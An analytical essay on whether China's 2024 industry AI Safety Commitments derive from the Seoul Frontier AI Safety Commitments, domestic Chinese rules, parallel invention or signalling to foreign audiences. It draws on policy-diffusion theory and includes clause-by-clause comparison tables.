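# Where China's industry AI safety commitments came from: Western frameworks, domestic sources and foreign audiences

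## The commitments, the frameworks and the dispute over their origin

The Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺), or 2024 Commitments, are a voluntary pledge on the safe development of AI that seventeen Chinese companies signed in December 2024. The signatories include most of China's leading developers of large language models, among them DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. The pledge resembles one that sixteen companies, only one of them Chinese, had made seven months earlier at an international summit in Seoul. In July 2025 Chinese institutions published two more documents with Western counterparts: a revised pledge, and a framework for managing the risks of the most advanced models from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute.

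How the resemblance arose is open to dispute. The Chinese drafters may have borrowed from the foreign texts, built on rules and pledges that already existed in China, reached similar conclusions because they faced a similar problem, or written with foreign readers in mind. The answer affects how much to read into the promises. If the drafters borrowed, ideas about AI risk are passing between the two industries even while the two governments agree on little. If they built on domestic sources, the promises may be narrower than their English translation suggests. If they wrote mainly for display abroad, the promises would be poor evidence of what the companies do at home.

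### What the companies promised

In the English text of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), each company makes six promises:

1. It will name a leader and a specialist team for AI safety and security, set "realistic safety risk baselines", and manage risk through the whole life of a model, with suitable measures for models it releases openly.
2. It will test models before it releases or updates them, including by red-teaming, in which experts attack a model on purpose to find its weaknesses.
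3. It will guard training data against poisoning (the planting of corrupt data) and keep users' data and business secrets behind encryption and access controls.
4. It will monitor the hardware and software its AI systems run on, probe them regularly for vulnerabilities, and keep an emergency procedure ready.
5. It will disclose its safety measures and tell the public what its models can do, where they fall short and what risks they carry.
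6. It will research the risks of frontier applications, such as AI agents and robots, and share the findings.

The first signatories include large technology companies or parts of them: Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, Ant Group and Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business. DeepSeek, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI are younger firms that build language models, while Megvii, SenseTime, iFlytek and Fourth Paradigm are from an older generation of AI companies. The others are 360, which sells security software, and China Mobile and China Telecom's AI subsidiary, which belong to state-owned telephone groups. Moonshot AI, a prominent model developer, is not among the signatories. Three companies are not listed under their usual English names. DeepSeek appears as "Beijing DeepQuest", a literal rendering of its Chinese name, MiniMax as "Shanghai Xiyu", and 01.AI as "Beijing Zero One Everything".

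Sources differ on the date of the commitments. AGORA, the online collection of AI governance documents that holds this English text, gives 1 December 2024, while Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) gives 24 December. The first of the month may be a placeholder, and both dates fall well after Seoul. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and reports on Chinese policy in English, is both a frequent source on this subject and a participant, having co-written the Shanghai framework.

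A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires a company to make. Governments often seek such promises as a stopgap. The companies that made the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), for instance, intended them to last until regulation on the same issues came into force. China has its own form, the self-discipline pledge (自律公约), which an industry association usually organises under state guidance. The 2024 Commitments contain no deadline and no penalty, so any force they have comes from the institutions behind them.

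### Two bureaucracies

The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) released the pledge. According to New America's *Translation* (2019), an English version of an earlier AIIA text, the alliance dates from 2017 and its members include China's top technology firms and universities. It is less independent than "industry alliance" might suggest, because its secretariat sits at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). Yu Xiaohui is both president of CAICT and secretary-general of the alliance.

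CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a research report on AI safety governance, states that the institute researched, drafted and issued the 2024 Commitments through the alliance, and that 22 companies had signed by then. The companies may have commented on drafts, but the reading and motives of the government institute's staff probably matter most to the question of origin.

The second bureaucracy belongs to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content, data and generative AI. It guides the national cybersecurity standards committee, Technical Committee 260 (TC260), whose best-known text on AI safety is the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). The CAC's side has powers that the alliance lacks. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), before a company can offer a chatbot or image generator to the Chinese public, it must register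 the system, test it against a bank of questions built on a TC260 document, and give regulators access. Provincial and national authorities must both approve. The tests are mainly for unlawful or politically harmful content, and companies had registered 302 systems under these rules by the end of 2024. The rules and their standards make up China's content-security regime.

"Domestic sources" can mean either the industry ministry's own tradition of pledges and reports or the cyberspace regulator's compulsory tests. The two sides also plan their standards separately. MIIT set up its own technical committee for AI standards in December 2024, and in January 2025 TC260 circulated a draft map of 24 current and future standards on AI safety, as Concordia AI reports. TC260's framework of September 2024 discusses AI systems that escape human control, but this doesn't establish that CAICT's drafters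 used it three months later. Establishing that would require some trace of the framework in the commitments' wording, or a person who worked on both.

### Scaling policies, thresholds and Seoul

A responsible scaling policy is a developer's written plan to strengthen safeguards, or halt, if it finds dangerous capabilities in its models. The name comes from Anthropic's version, and other companies use different names. The plan sets a threshold in advance, which is a level of capability or risk at which the developer must take a stated measure. For example, the threshold might be a model's ability to guide an untrained person through making a nerve agent, and the measure might be withholding the model's release until safeguards reliably block that help. CAICT describes OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as having four levels of risk and allowing OpenAI to deploy only models rated medium or lower.

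Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul Commitments, to the British and South Korean governments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. They agreed to identify thresholds for severe risks. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* announced that they had also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not sufficiently mitigate its risks.

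Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company among the sixteen, and it later signed the 2024 Commitments too. According to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), the organisers had approached several other Chinese firms about joining before the Seoul summit. At least some Chinese developers therefore probably knew of the Seoul text well before CAICT had its own pledge to offer them.

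The Chinese documents differ in how close they come to a scaling policy. The 2024 Commitments mention "baselines" but state no measure for any of them. The Shanghai framework of July 2025 sets warning signs ("yellow lines") and unacceptable outcomes ("red lines") in advance, and is the closest of the Chinese documents to a Western scaling policy.

### One word for safety and security

English-speaking specialists usually separate AI safety, which covers harm a system may cause through misuse or by acting against its makers' intentions, from AI security, which covers attacks on the system and theft from it. The Chinese word anquan (安全) covers both, and in Chinese policy it also includes political stability and content control. New America's English translation of the alliance's 2019 draft pledge renders one stock phrase as "secure/safe and controllable", keeping both meanings.

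A translator of the 2024 Commitments has to make that choice repeatedly. In the revised pledge's Chinese wording, the second promise begins 开展模型安全测试 ("conduct model anquan testing"). If the translator writes "safety testing", a Western reader pictures evaluators checking whether the model would help to build a weapon or resist being switched off. With "security testing", the same sentence seems to be about engineers trying to steal data from the model or break its filters. A Chinese compliance officer might think first of the CAC's question bank.

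The official English translations of anquan vary. The 2024 phrase is "safety and security testing". In CnAISDA's *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025), the bilingual text of the revised pledge, it is "security and safety testing". (CnAISDA is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of Chinese institutions that presents itself abroad as the country's counterpart to an AI safety institute.) A few words later in the same sentence, anquan is translated as just "safety". Where the document discusses infrastructure, it uses "security" alone.

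Translators of higher-level documents have had the same problem. Concordia AI points out that the official English version of a major Communist Party decision of July 2024 called for oversight of AI "safety", where translations of some earlier documents had used "security". It is unclear from the English alone whether the policy had changed or only the translation. Any comparison of an English version of the Chinese pledge with the Seoul text therefore partly reflects translators' word choices, and the appearance of "safety" in both is weak evidence of where the pledge came from.

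### The rival accounts

About a month after the pledge appeared, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace wrote that there were "good reasons to believe" the Seoul commitments had directly inspired it, because the two texts made similar promises and in places used identical language. CAICT and the alliance presented the pledge as a Chinese initiative, but Singer argues that this is consistent with borrowing. In China, he says, an idea about governance needs traceable Chinese roots to be legitimate, so officials tend to launch a domestic version of an international project in the Party's own vocabulary. He cites as a precedent the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China announced two weeks before it signed the British-led Bletchley Declaration on AI risk in November 2023.

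That argument answers the objection, but if officials would put a Chinese label on both borrowed and home-grown texts, the label isn't evidence for either side. The precedent is also an imperfect fit, because in 2023 the Chinese document came out before the foreign one, and in 2024 it came out after. The episode shows a preference for having a Chinese version, but it doesn't show that anyone copied.

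Singer made the argument more gently in a later paper with two co-authors, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025). The paper still says that the pledge closely mirrors the Seoul Commitments, and it describes Chinese developers and researchers as adapting measures that others had pioneered abroad. But it also describes good practice spreading "through locally grown institutions", which gives the Chinese side a larger role than imitation. Because Singer co-wrote this paper and wrote the earlier piece, the two should not count as independent judgments.

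The case for domestic roots starts with what already existed in China before Seoul. The alliance had drafted a self-discipline pledge for the AI industry as early as May 2019, and companies with public chatbots were already testing them because the CAC required it. CAICT traces the safety framework in its 2026 report to its own earlier publications, including a 2021 white paper on trustworthy AI and a 2022 AI safety framework. However, CAICT claims this lineage for the report, not for the 2024 commitments, and Singer would expect it to make such a claim in any case. The case for domestic roots depends on whether the older Chinese texts contain the specific promises made in 2024 or only their general spirit.

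Chinese companies may also have arrived at similar commitments independently, without a source text. A company that sells a large language model has its own reasons to put someone in charge of risk, attack the model before customers do, and warn users of its limits. Red-teaming was already among the 2023 White House commitments, so even if that promise came from the West, it need not have come from Seoul. Independent invention is a better explanation for generic commitments like these than for wording that two drafters would be unlikely to choose separately. Full independence is hard to believe, though. Concordia AI records that when CAICT asked the signatories in early 2025 to report on their progress, it referred them to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The request came after the signing, so it can't prove which documents the drafters consulted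 in 2024, but they were plainly keeping up with Western practice.

The remaining account is that the commitments were written for a foreign audience. In its English version the preamble calls self-discipline "key to earning the trust of the global community", which suggests that the document was not meant only for domestic use. The revised pledge came out under CnAISDA, which Elmgren and colleagues regard as designed primarily to represent China in international discussions of AI governance. This account explains why Chinese institutions would publish and translate such a pledge, but not where they got its contents. A pledge written for foreigners could still draw on domestic sources, though a writer who wants foreigners to recognise it has a motive to make it resemble their own documents.

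All four accounts can be true at once. CAICT's staff could have taken the idea of a joint pledge and some of its headings from Seoul, filled them with tests that Chinese companies were already running for the CAC, added a few precautions that any competent engineer would list, and written the preamble for readers abroad. The useful question is which account explains which part of the text.

A drafting record would answer much of this, but none is known to have been published. The closest substitute is a short passage in which CAICT surveys the industry's self-discipline efforts. CAICT describes how it drafted the 2024 Commitments, turns to the revised version, and then gives the Seoul Commitments as another example, without suggesting that one came from the other. It might have written the same passage whether or not it had borrowed, since it would have had little reason to acknowledge borrowing.

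## How borrowing, parallel invention and signalling can be told apart

Without a drafting record, the origin of the 2024 Commitments has to be inferred from wording, dates, contacts and conduct. Political scientists have long faced the same problem with tax reforms, pension schemes and investment treaties, which many countries tend to adopt within a few years of one another. In *Introduction*, which opens a journal symposium on the worldwide spread of free markets and democracy, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) say that policy diffusion occurs when earlier choices in other countries systematically influence a government's decision. Their null hypothesis is that each government decided independently.

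### Why similarity proves little

Countries that watch each other may copy each other's policies, so their decisions are not independent evidence of what causes a policy. If ten countries with ageing populations cut their pensions, a researcher may count ten cases of ageing leading to cuts, even if only one country reacted to ageing and the other nine copied it. This is called Galton's problem, after the Victorian statistician Francis Galton.

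The opposite mistake, which matters more here, is to see copying where each government acted independently. Braun and Gilardi (2006), in *Taking 'Galton's Problem' Seriously*, call this pattern "spurious diffusion". As an example, they cite two other scholars who argue that American legal style spread abroad because other countries were liberalising their economies and dividing political power, not because they imitated America. This explanation assumes that the problem has a rational solution which many people would find unaided. Braun and Gilardi call that assumption questionable but defensible.

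*A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* (Volden, Ting and Carpenter, 2008) shows how easily borrowing and parallel invention can be confused. In its model, governments know a policy's ideological position but not how well it works, which they may learn between the model's two periods. In one variant each government learns only from its own experience, while in the other governments learn from one another's experiments. The variants behave so similarly that governments learning only from their own experience could have produced much of the accepted evidence for diffusion.

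Adam (2016), in *Simulating policy diffusion through learning*, supported the criticism with a computer simulation. He placed 49 imaginary states on a seven-by-seven grid, started them all on the worse of two policies, and let them switch or stay over ten rounds. In some runs, states judged a policy only by their own results, while in others they relied mainly on their neighbours' results. Adam concluded that researchers who take clusters of similar policies as proof of diffusion risk seeing it where there is none. Reversals under an unchanged government were a better sign of diffusion, because they were characteristic of states that learned from each other. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein, for instance, agreed to a spelling reform in 1996, undid it in 1998 and joined a similar one in 2006. The Chinese pledge has been released once and revised once, which is too short a history for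 that test.

A copied safety pledge can reveal more about its origin than a copied tax cut, which leaves only a number, because the drafter may also have copied phrases, headings and the order of topics. Those details provide most of the information about where a pledge came from.

### How policies and practices travel

Simmons and colleagues distinguish four mechanisms of diffusion and suggest how to test for each.

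Coercion means that a powerful country or institution changes a weaker one's incentives. To show it, a researcher has to identify the coercer, establish that it wanted the policy, and find the means by which it applied pressure. If the International Monetary Fund coerced countries into adopting a policy, for example, the adopters should be the countries that depend on its loans. There is no sign that any foreign body has that kind of power over CAICT. A softer form of coercion, in which powerful countries shape how everyone else discusses a subject, is harder to rule out.

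Competition means following a rival for fear of losing business to it. One of the symposium's studies found that developing countries were much more likely to sign an investment treaty once their main competitors for trade and investment had signed. If the same is true of AI, companies with foreign customers would be the most eager to match a Western pledge. Competition is therefore a better explanation for the signatures of firms that sell models abroad than for those of state-owned telecom groups whose customers are mainly Chinese.

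Gilardi (2016) defines learning as the influence of a policy's consequences in one place on policy in another, so success abroad should make adoption more likely. Seven months after Seoul, nobody could have shown that the Seoul Commitments had prevented any harm. But Gilardi counts other kinds of success too, including success in dealing with the difficulties of putting a policy into practice. CAICT could at least have learned from Seoul that sixteen competing companies were willing to sign the same text.

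In emulation, a government adopts what its peers, or experts it respects, regard as proper, without needing to see results. Simmons and colleagues cite research finding that many countries ratified International Labour Organization treaties guaranteeing welfare rights, but that ratification led to higher welfare spending only in developed countries. They add that this need not be bad faith, since a government can accept a norm that it can't yet afford to carry out.

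Gilardi (2010) concedes that the evidence usually can't separate competition, learning and emulation convincingly. Someone who learns only from admired peers, for example, is close to emulating them. For the Chinese pledge, it may be enough to show that some foreign influence took place, without settling which of the three it was.

Institutional isomorphism is a similar theory about organisations instead of governments. *The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) describes three processes that make organisations in the same field grow alike. Coercive isomorphism results from pressure by bodies on which an organisation depends. Mimetic isomorphism is imitation when nobody is sure what works. Normative isomorphism comes from professions whose members carry the same training and standards from one employer to the next.

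This is useful because two resemblances need explaining. The seventeen Chinese companies made identical promises because a ministry's research institute gave them all the same text, which is closest to the coercive process even though signing was voluntary. That does not explain why the text resembles the one from Seoul, which could be due to imitation under uncertainty or to a shared profession of AI safety researchers. Imitation requires only that the drafters read the foreign document, whereas a shared profession should leave evidence in careers, co-authored papers and meetings.

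### Rebuilding a foreign idea

Borrowers may change what they borrow. In *How Ideas Spread* (2004), Acharya uses the term localisation for local actors changing a foreign idea to fit their own beliefs and practices. They may attach it to an existing local norm and drop the parts that don't fit. Acharya expects localisation where local norms are strong, where respected insiders promote the idea, and where the idea can raise the standing of existing institutions without replacing them.

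His main case is the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). From 1986 the Soviet Union, Canada and Australia each proposed an Asian security body modelled on a European one and on its idea of "common security". ASEAN's governments were wary because the proposals came from outsiders and because the European model involved binding obligations and intrusive inspection, whereas ASEAN preferred informal consensus. A network of the region's own think tanks then helped rework the idea as "cooperative security" and promoted it as a local initiative. The new version kept the principles of including every power and rejecting deterrence, but dropped the legalistic measures and the link to countries' domestic politics. The forum that followed in 1994 had voluntary measures and no secretariat.

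Localisation can also fail. A few years later, Thailand's foreign minister urged ASEAN to relax its rule against interfering in members' internal affairs. The idea, which had roots in Western thinking about humanitarian intervention, produced only some weak policy instruments. According to Acharya, it was harder to adapt locally because it threatened a rule central to ASEAN's identity.

If CAICT localised the Seoul Commitments, its text should omit whatever would have disturbed existing Chinese institutions and express the rest in familiar official vocabulary. But a pledge with purely Chinese roots would also use that vocabulary. In principle, dates can separate the two explanations. Localisation is the better explanation if a promise had no Chinese precedent before the foreign text and then appeared in Chinese official language, but if the promise was already in a Chinese rule, the foreign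 text isn't needed to explain it.

Singer claims that Chinese officials want domestic roots for imported ideas. Acharya retells a similar case from the Soviet Union, where defence experts who favoured the Western idea of a purely defensive military posture revived a defensive tradition from Soviet history, partly to avoid seeming to borrow from the West.

### Cheap and costly signals

A signal is an act meant to change what others believe about the sender. It is informative only if an insincere sender would find it harder to send than a sincere one. Sincere and insincere companies can say "we take safety seriously" equally easily, so the statement isn't informative. Letting outside testers examine a model before release is more informative because it is easy for a company that has done the safety work and much harder for one that hasn't.

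Expense alone doesn't make a signal costly in this sense. A lavish launch event is expensive for careful and careless companies alike, so it doesn't help tell them apart. A promise that is easy to make can become costly later if it is precise enough for outsiders to detect a breach. It is almost impossible to show that a company has broken a promise to "manage risk responsibly", but a promise to withhold any model that scores above a stated level on a test can be checked if outsiders can see the score.

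Simmons and colleagues report that governments, including some that Amnesty International criticises for abuses, sign human rights treaties to signal their commitment to global norms. A company's signature on a pledge without deadlines or penalties should be treated as about equally weak evidence of commitment until the company follows it with some act that requires a sacrifice. But signing a pledge that is easy to make does not prove insincerity, because sincere companies sign such pledges too.

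### Content and motive

Much of the argument about the Chinese pledge runs together two questions: where its content came from, and why anyone published it. An answer to one doesn't settle the other. A hospital that copies another hospital's surgical checklist may follow it scrupulously, and a company may boast to foreigners about a safety procedure that it devised itself. Crossing the possible sources with the possible purposes gives six combinations:

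| Source of the content | Published to change what companies do | Published to impress foreign readers |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign text | CAICT finds the foreign promises useful and wants Chinese companies to keep them | CAICT repeats promises that foreigners will recognise and does little to check them |
| Earlier Chinese rules and pledges | CAICT gathers scattered duties into one list | CAICT presents existing duties as a safety pledge |
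| The drafters' own reasoning | CAICT writes down precautions that it thinks companies should take | CAICT publicises precautions that companies take anyway |

Borrowing, parallel invention and signalling can overlap in one document. The signalling might also be meant for a domestic audience. For example, an institute under MIIT could want to show the Chinese leadership that it, as well as the CAC, is managing AI safety.

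Braun and Gilardi's model of policy change helps to explain why adoption reveals so little about motive. In the model a government adopts a new policy when

$$nU_j - mU_i > \frac{C}{p}$$

Here *U<sub>j</sub>* is the government's benefit from the new policy, in votes and in closeness to its own preferences, and *U<sub>i</sub>* is its benefit from the old one. The effectiveness of the new and old policies is given by *n* and *m*, the cost of changing by *C*, and the chance that the attempt succeeds by *p*. A government that learns that a policy works abroad raises its estimate of *n*. If the policy is fashionable and adopting it brings prestige, *U<sub>j</sub>* goes up instead. Either change can push the left side over the threshold, and the resulting adoption looks the same to an observer.

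The model concerns governments and votes, so it fits CAICT only loosely. Still, a voluntary pledge with no penalties is easy to adopt, so *C* is small, and a modest belief in the pledge's usefulness or a modest gain in reputation would be enough reason to adopt it. The Shanghai framework's red and yellow lines would be a greater burden if they were applied, so adopting them would require a stronger reason.

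### What each account predicts

Borrowing, parallel invention and signalling would each leave different evidence. Signalling has its own column in the table, although it explains why companies made the commitments rather than where the commitments came from.

| Evidence | Borrowing from abroad | Chinese sources | Parallel invention | Signalling abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Unusual phrases or an order of topics shared with the foreign text, perhaps with awkward parts removed | Phrases and requirements from older Chinese texts | The same broad ideas in different words and detail | Terms familiar to foreigners, above all in the title, preamble and translation |
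| Order of dates | The foreign text comes first | The same promises exist in China before the foreign text | Either order, after the shared problem appears | Release close to a summit or other foreign event |
| Citations | Foreign texts in drafts or working papers, though perhaps not in the final version | Older Chinese texts | None needed | Open references to international efforts |
| Contacts between authors | Drafters met the foreign authors or knew their work well | Drafters worked on the older Chinese texts | None needed | People who deal with foreign governments take part |
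| Language of release | Chinese first, with or without a translation | Chinese, with a translation late or never | Chinese, with a translation late or never | English at the same time or soon after |
| Later conduct | No clear prediction | Companies go on doing what older rules required | Companies take the precautions with or without a pledge | Publicity continues while costly measures lag |

A Chinese clause written before May 2024 can't derive from the Seoul Commitments, although it might derive from an earlier Western text. A later date shows only that borrowing was possible, as does a meeting between authors. A company's conduct is also hard to interpret. It might break a promise because it never meant it or, like the poorer countries that ratified the labour treaties, because it lacked the means to keep it. It might also keep a promise only because the CAC would otherwise punish it.

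### Why an oddity counts for more than a commonplace

Scholars who compare handwritten copies of an old book look for shared mistakes, since two scribes can both write a correct sentence without seeing each other's work but are unlikely to make the same odd error. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives this intuition a number:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{chance of the evidence if the drafter borrowed}}{\text{chance of the evidence if not}}$$

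In an invented example, a foreign pledge and a later Chinese one both say, "Companies will test each model before release, and test it again after every sixfold increase in computing power." Testing before release is a common commitment, but "sixfold" is an unusual choice because fivefold or tenfold would work as well. Before reading the clause, an observer thinks borrowing is as likely as not, so the odds are one to one. All numbers below are illustrative.

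| Evidence, taken separately | Chance if borrowed | Chance if not | Ratio | Resulting probability of borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pledges require a test before release | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 54% |
| Both require a new test after a sixfold increase | 30% | 1% | 30 | 97% |
| The same sixfold rule, once an older Chinese text with it comes to light | 30% | 25% | 1.2 | 55% |

The commonplace barely changes the odds of borrowing, because it would be expected either way. The oddity raises them from even to thirty to one. Most borrowers in the example would have left it out, but it is much rarer still among drafters who didn't borrow. The last row shows that the oddity loses nearly all its force as evidence once a domestic source for "sixfold" turns up, because the phrase is then no longer surprising under the rival explanation. A striking parallel between the Chinese pledge and the Seoul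 commitments is therefore weak evidence of borrowing until someone has searched older Chinese texts for it. The search has to use the Chinese wording, because a translator could have created the parallel.

If the Chinese pledge lacked the sixfold rule, the probability of borrowing would fall only from 50% to 41%, given a 70% chance that the rule would be absent under borrowing and a 99% chance otherwise. Localisation makes the rule's absence even weaker evidence, because a drafter who trims a foreign text is likely to remove its unusual features first.

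The ratios for several weak matches can be multiplied together only if each match is separate evidence. Six commonplace precautions, each with a ratio of 1.19, would then give odds of about 2.8 to one, or a probability of 74%. But a drafter who thinks of testing models before release will probably also think of protecting data and watching for vulnerabilities, without any help from abroad, so the six matches together are much weaker evidence of borrowing than that figure suggests.

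## The 2024 Commitments compared with the Seoul Commitments

The Seoul Commitments consist of a list of "current best practices" and eight numbered paragraphs on severe risks. Most of the close parallels with the Chinese pledge are in the list, which largely repeats promises that American companies made in 2023. The Chinese pledge has almost nothing equivalent to the numbered paragraphs, which contain what was new in Seoul, above all the promise to stop if a model becomes too dangerous.

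### What the companies promised in Seoul

The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists eight best practices. Companies will red-team their frontier models "for severe and novel threats", using both their own staff and outsiders. They will work towards sharing information, protect their unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from hackers and insiders, and encourage outsiders to report vulnerabilities. They will help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, and report publicly on their models' capabilities, limitations and suitable uses. They will also prioritise research on risks to society and build AI that helps with "the world's greatest challenges".

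In the numbered paragraphs of the Seoul Commitments, each company undertakes to assess risks across a model's life cycle (I) and to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated (II). It will explain how its safeguards will keep risks below those thresholds (III) and decide beforehand what to do if a model reaches one (IV). If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, the company will not develop or deploy the model. It will keep improving its ability to do these things (V) and assign people and resources to them (VI). It will tell the public how it is carrying out its promises, except where this would increase the risk or reveal sensitive business information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit (VII). It will also explain how governments, academics and other outsiders are involved (VIII). Each company was to publish all this in a safety framework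 before the next summit, in France.

Safety researchers particularly welcomed the thresholds and the promise to halt. In Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio singles out the commitment to halt models that pose extreme risks, though he wants regulation to back it up. Beth Barnes, founder of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, says international agreement on "red lines" is vital.

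### Clause by clause

The six Chinese promises contain about seventeen separate undertakings in the China AI Industry Alliance's English text. In the table, a close match means both documents commit a company to essentially the same act. A loose match means they cover the same subject but commit the company to different acts or to protecting different things. The Chinese terms come from the revised pledge of July 2025, which Secrss (2025), a Chinese cybersecurity news site, reproduced in both languages. The first five promises in the revised pledge are worded almost the same in English as in 2024, but the sixth is substantially different.

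| 2024 Commitments | Chinese term in the 2025 revision | Nearest passage in the Seoul text | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Name a safety leader and a specialist team | 安全负责人 | VI: assign roles, responsibilities and resources | Close |
| I. Set "realistic safety risk baselines" | 安全风险基线 | II: set thresholds for intolerable risk | Loose |
| I. Take suitable measures for open-source releases | 开源 | None | None |
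| I. Manage risk through the whole life cycle | 全生命周期 | I: assess risk across the life cycle | Close |
| I. Set out how to identify and mitigate risk | 风险识别和应对流程及措施 | III and IV: explain how mitigations will keep risk below the thresholds | Loose |
| II. Red-team models before release or update | 红队测试 | Best practices: red-team for severe and novel threats | Close |
| II. Test large models for use in industry, education, health care, finance and law | 工业、教育、医疗、金融、法律 | None | None |
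| III. Detect and deal with data poisoning | 数据投毒 | None | None |
| III. Encrypt operational data and restrict access to it | 加密存储与访问控制 | None | None |
| IV. Monitor and protect software and hardware | 软硬件安全监测和防护 | Best practices: protect unreleased model weights | Loose |
| IV. Run penetration tests and report vulnerabilities | 安全渗透测试 | Best practices: encourage outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities | Loose |
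| IV. Keep an emergency procedure ready | 应急响应机制 | None | None |
| V. Disclose safety measures | 安全治理实践举措 | VII: tell the public how the company carries out its commitments | Loose |
| V. State a model's capabilities, fields of use and limitations | 功能、适用领域以及局限性 | Best practices: report capabilities, limitations and suitable uses | Close |
| VI. Research the risks of frontier applications | 前沿安全研究 | Best practices: research risks to society | Close |
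| VI. Share research findings with the public | 披露研究成果 | Best practices: work towards sharing information | Loose |
| VI. Build AI that helps with society's "most pressing challenges" | 帮助应对社会面临的挑战 | Best practices: build AI that helps with the world's greatest challenges | Close |

That makes six close matches, six loose ones and five undertakings with no counterpart. Four of the six close matches are with the best practices. Dividing the clauses differently would change these totals. Still, Elmgren and colleagues' claim that the Chinese pledge closely mirrors Seoul's is right for only about a third of it.

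The table rates red-teaming as a close match because both documents call for it, but the rating is borderline. The Seoul signatories are looking for severe threats, while the Chinese signatories are testing for safety and reliability generally, and the Chinese text doesn't mention outside testers. A report on AI risk that CAICT published in December 2024, the same month as the pledge, suggests what the institute means by red-teaming. The red teams it describes imitate real attackers. They search source code and third-party software for flaws and back doors, and they try to trick a model with hostile inputs. This is mostly computer security, and a company could do all of it well without finding out whether its model helps amateurs make a weapon.

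The two pledges match only loosely on infrastructure, because Seoul's signatories promise to protect their unreleased model weights, while the Chinese signatories promise to protect the systems on which AI runs. The Chinese pledge never mentions weights, which makes some sense for companies such as DeepSeek that release theirs publicly. This practice may also explain why the Chinese pledge has a clause on open-source releases and Seoul's doesn't.

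The two sets of commitments are more alike on disclosure. Both groups promise to make their safety measures public, but the Seoul signatories committed to publishing a specific document by a deadline, while a Chinese signatory could keep its promise with a paragraph on its website.

The Seoul Commitments apply only to models at least as capable as the most advanced existing ones, while the Chinese commitments cover AI models in general and add tests for large ones.

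*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) quotes the 2024 pledge as promising continuous tests that include "alignment checks", meaning checks on whether a model behaves as its makers intend. The term is so specialised that it would be far better evidence of a Western source than anything in the alliance's published English translation. But neither it nor the other two passages the paper quotes from the pledge appear in that translation or in either language of the 2025 revision. Zhang and colleagues cite a WeChat post by the alliance and disclose that they used AI tools to translate Chinese sources, so the words may come from a faulty translation or a different document. "Alignment checks" shouldn't count as evidence until someone finds it in the Chinese original.

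### Is a risk baseline a softened threshold?

The closest Chinese equivalent to Seoul's thresholds is the promise to set "realistic safety risk baselines". In the revised Chinese text, companies set baselines that "fit actual needs" (符合实际需求). A baseline in this sense is normally a minimum standard that a product has to meet, whereas a threshold marks a level of danger. For example, a company might set a baseline requiring a chatbot to refuse 95% of the harmful requests in a test set before launch. If the chatbot refuses only 90%, the engineers adjust it and test again.

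The baseline in the first Chinese commitment is arguably a diluted form of the Seoul thresholds. A company sets both in advance. The baseline also comes shortly before a promise to set out how the company will identify and mitigate risk, much as Seoul's paragraph on thresholds comes before its paragraph on mitigation. Without the intolerable risks and the duty to halt, the Seoul text would resemble the first Chinese commitment.

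The vocabulary makes this less likely to be an accident of translation. In its December report, CAICT says that sixteen companies agreed in Seoul to set "risk thresholds" (风险阈值) and to pause development and deployment when the risk is too great. Elsewhere in the report, it uses "risk baseline" (风险基线) for the standard against which developers test models with a toolkit from Singapore. The institute therefore knew about Seoul's thresholds and had a Chinese term for them but used a different term in its own pledge, so ignorance doesn't explain the omission. The vocabulary doesn't show whether the drafters started from a threshold and weakened it or were thinking of ordinary product testing all along.

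The difference is large in practice. The UK and Republic of Korea governments expect companies to explain how they chose their thresholds, give examples of intolerable situations, and define thresholds clearly enough to assess whether a model has breached them. A Chinese signatory can choose any baseline it considers realistic, keep it private and change it later, and the pledge sets no consequences for missing it.

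### Two older pledges as a check

Comparing the Chinese pledge with the White House commitments and the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct can show whether it resembles the Seoul Commitments in particular or any pledge of this kind. The first seven companies made the White House commitments in July 2023, and CAICT counted sixteen companies by November 2024. G7 leaders published the Hiroshima code for developers of advanced AI in October 2023.

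| Promise | 2024 Commitments | Seoul | White House | Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report capabilities, limits and suitable uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Research AI's risks to society | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Use AI to help with great challenges | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Create internal structures for managing risk | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
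| Manage risk across the life cycle | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Protect personal data | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Help users recognise AI-generated content | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | No | Yes | No | No |

The 2024 Commitments closely match the Seoul Commitments on six points. All six have a counterpart in the Hiroshima code, and four have one in the White House commitments. Only the thresholds distinguish the Seoul Commitments from both older documents, and the 2024 Commitments don't include them. On content alone, then, the 2024 Commitments overlap with voluntary AI pledges in general, not specifically with Seoul.

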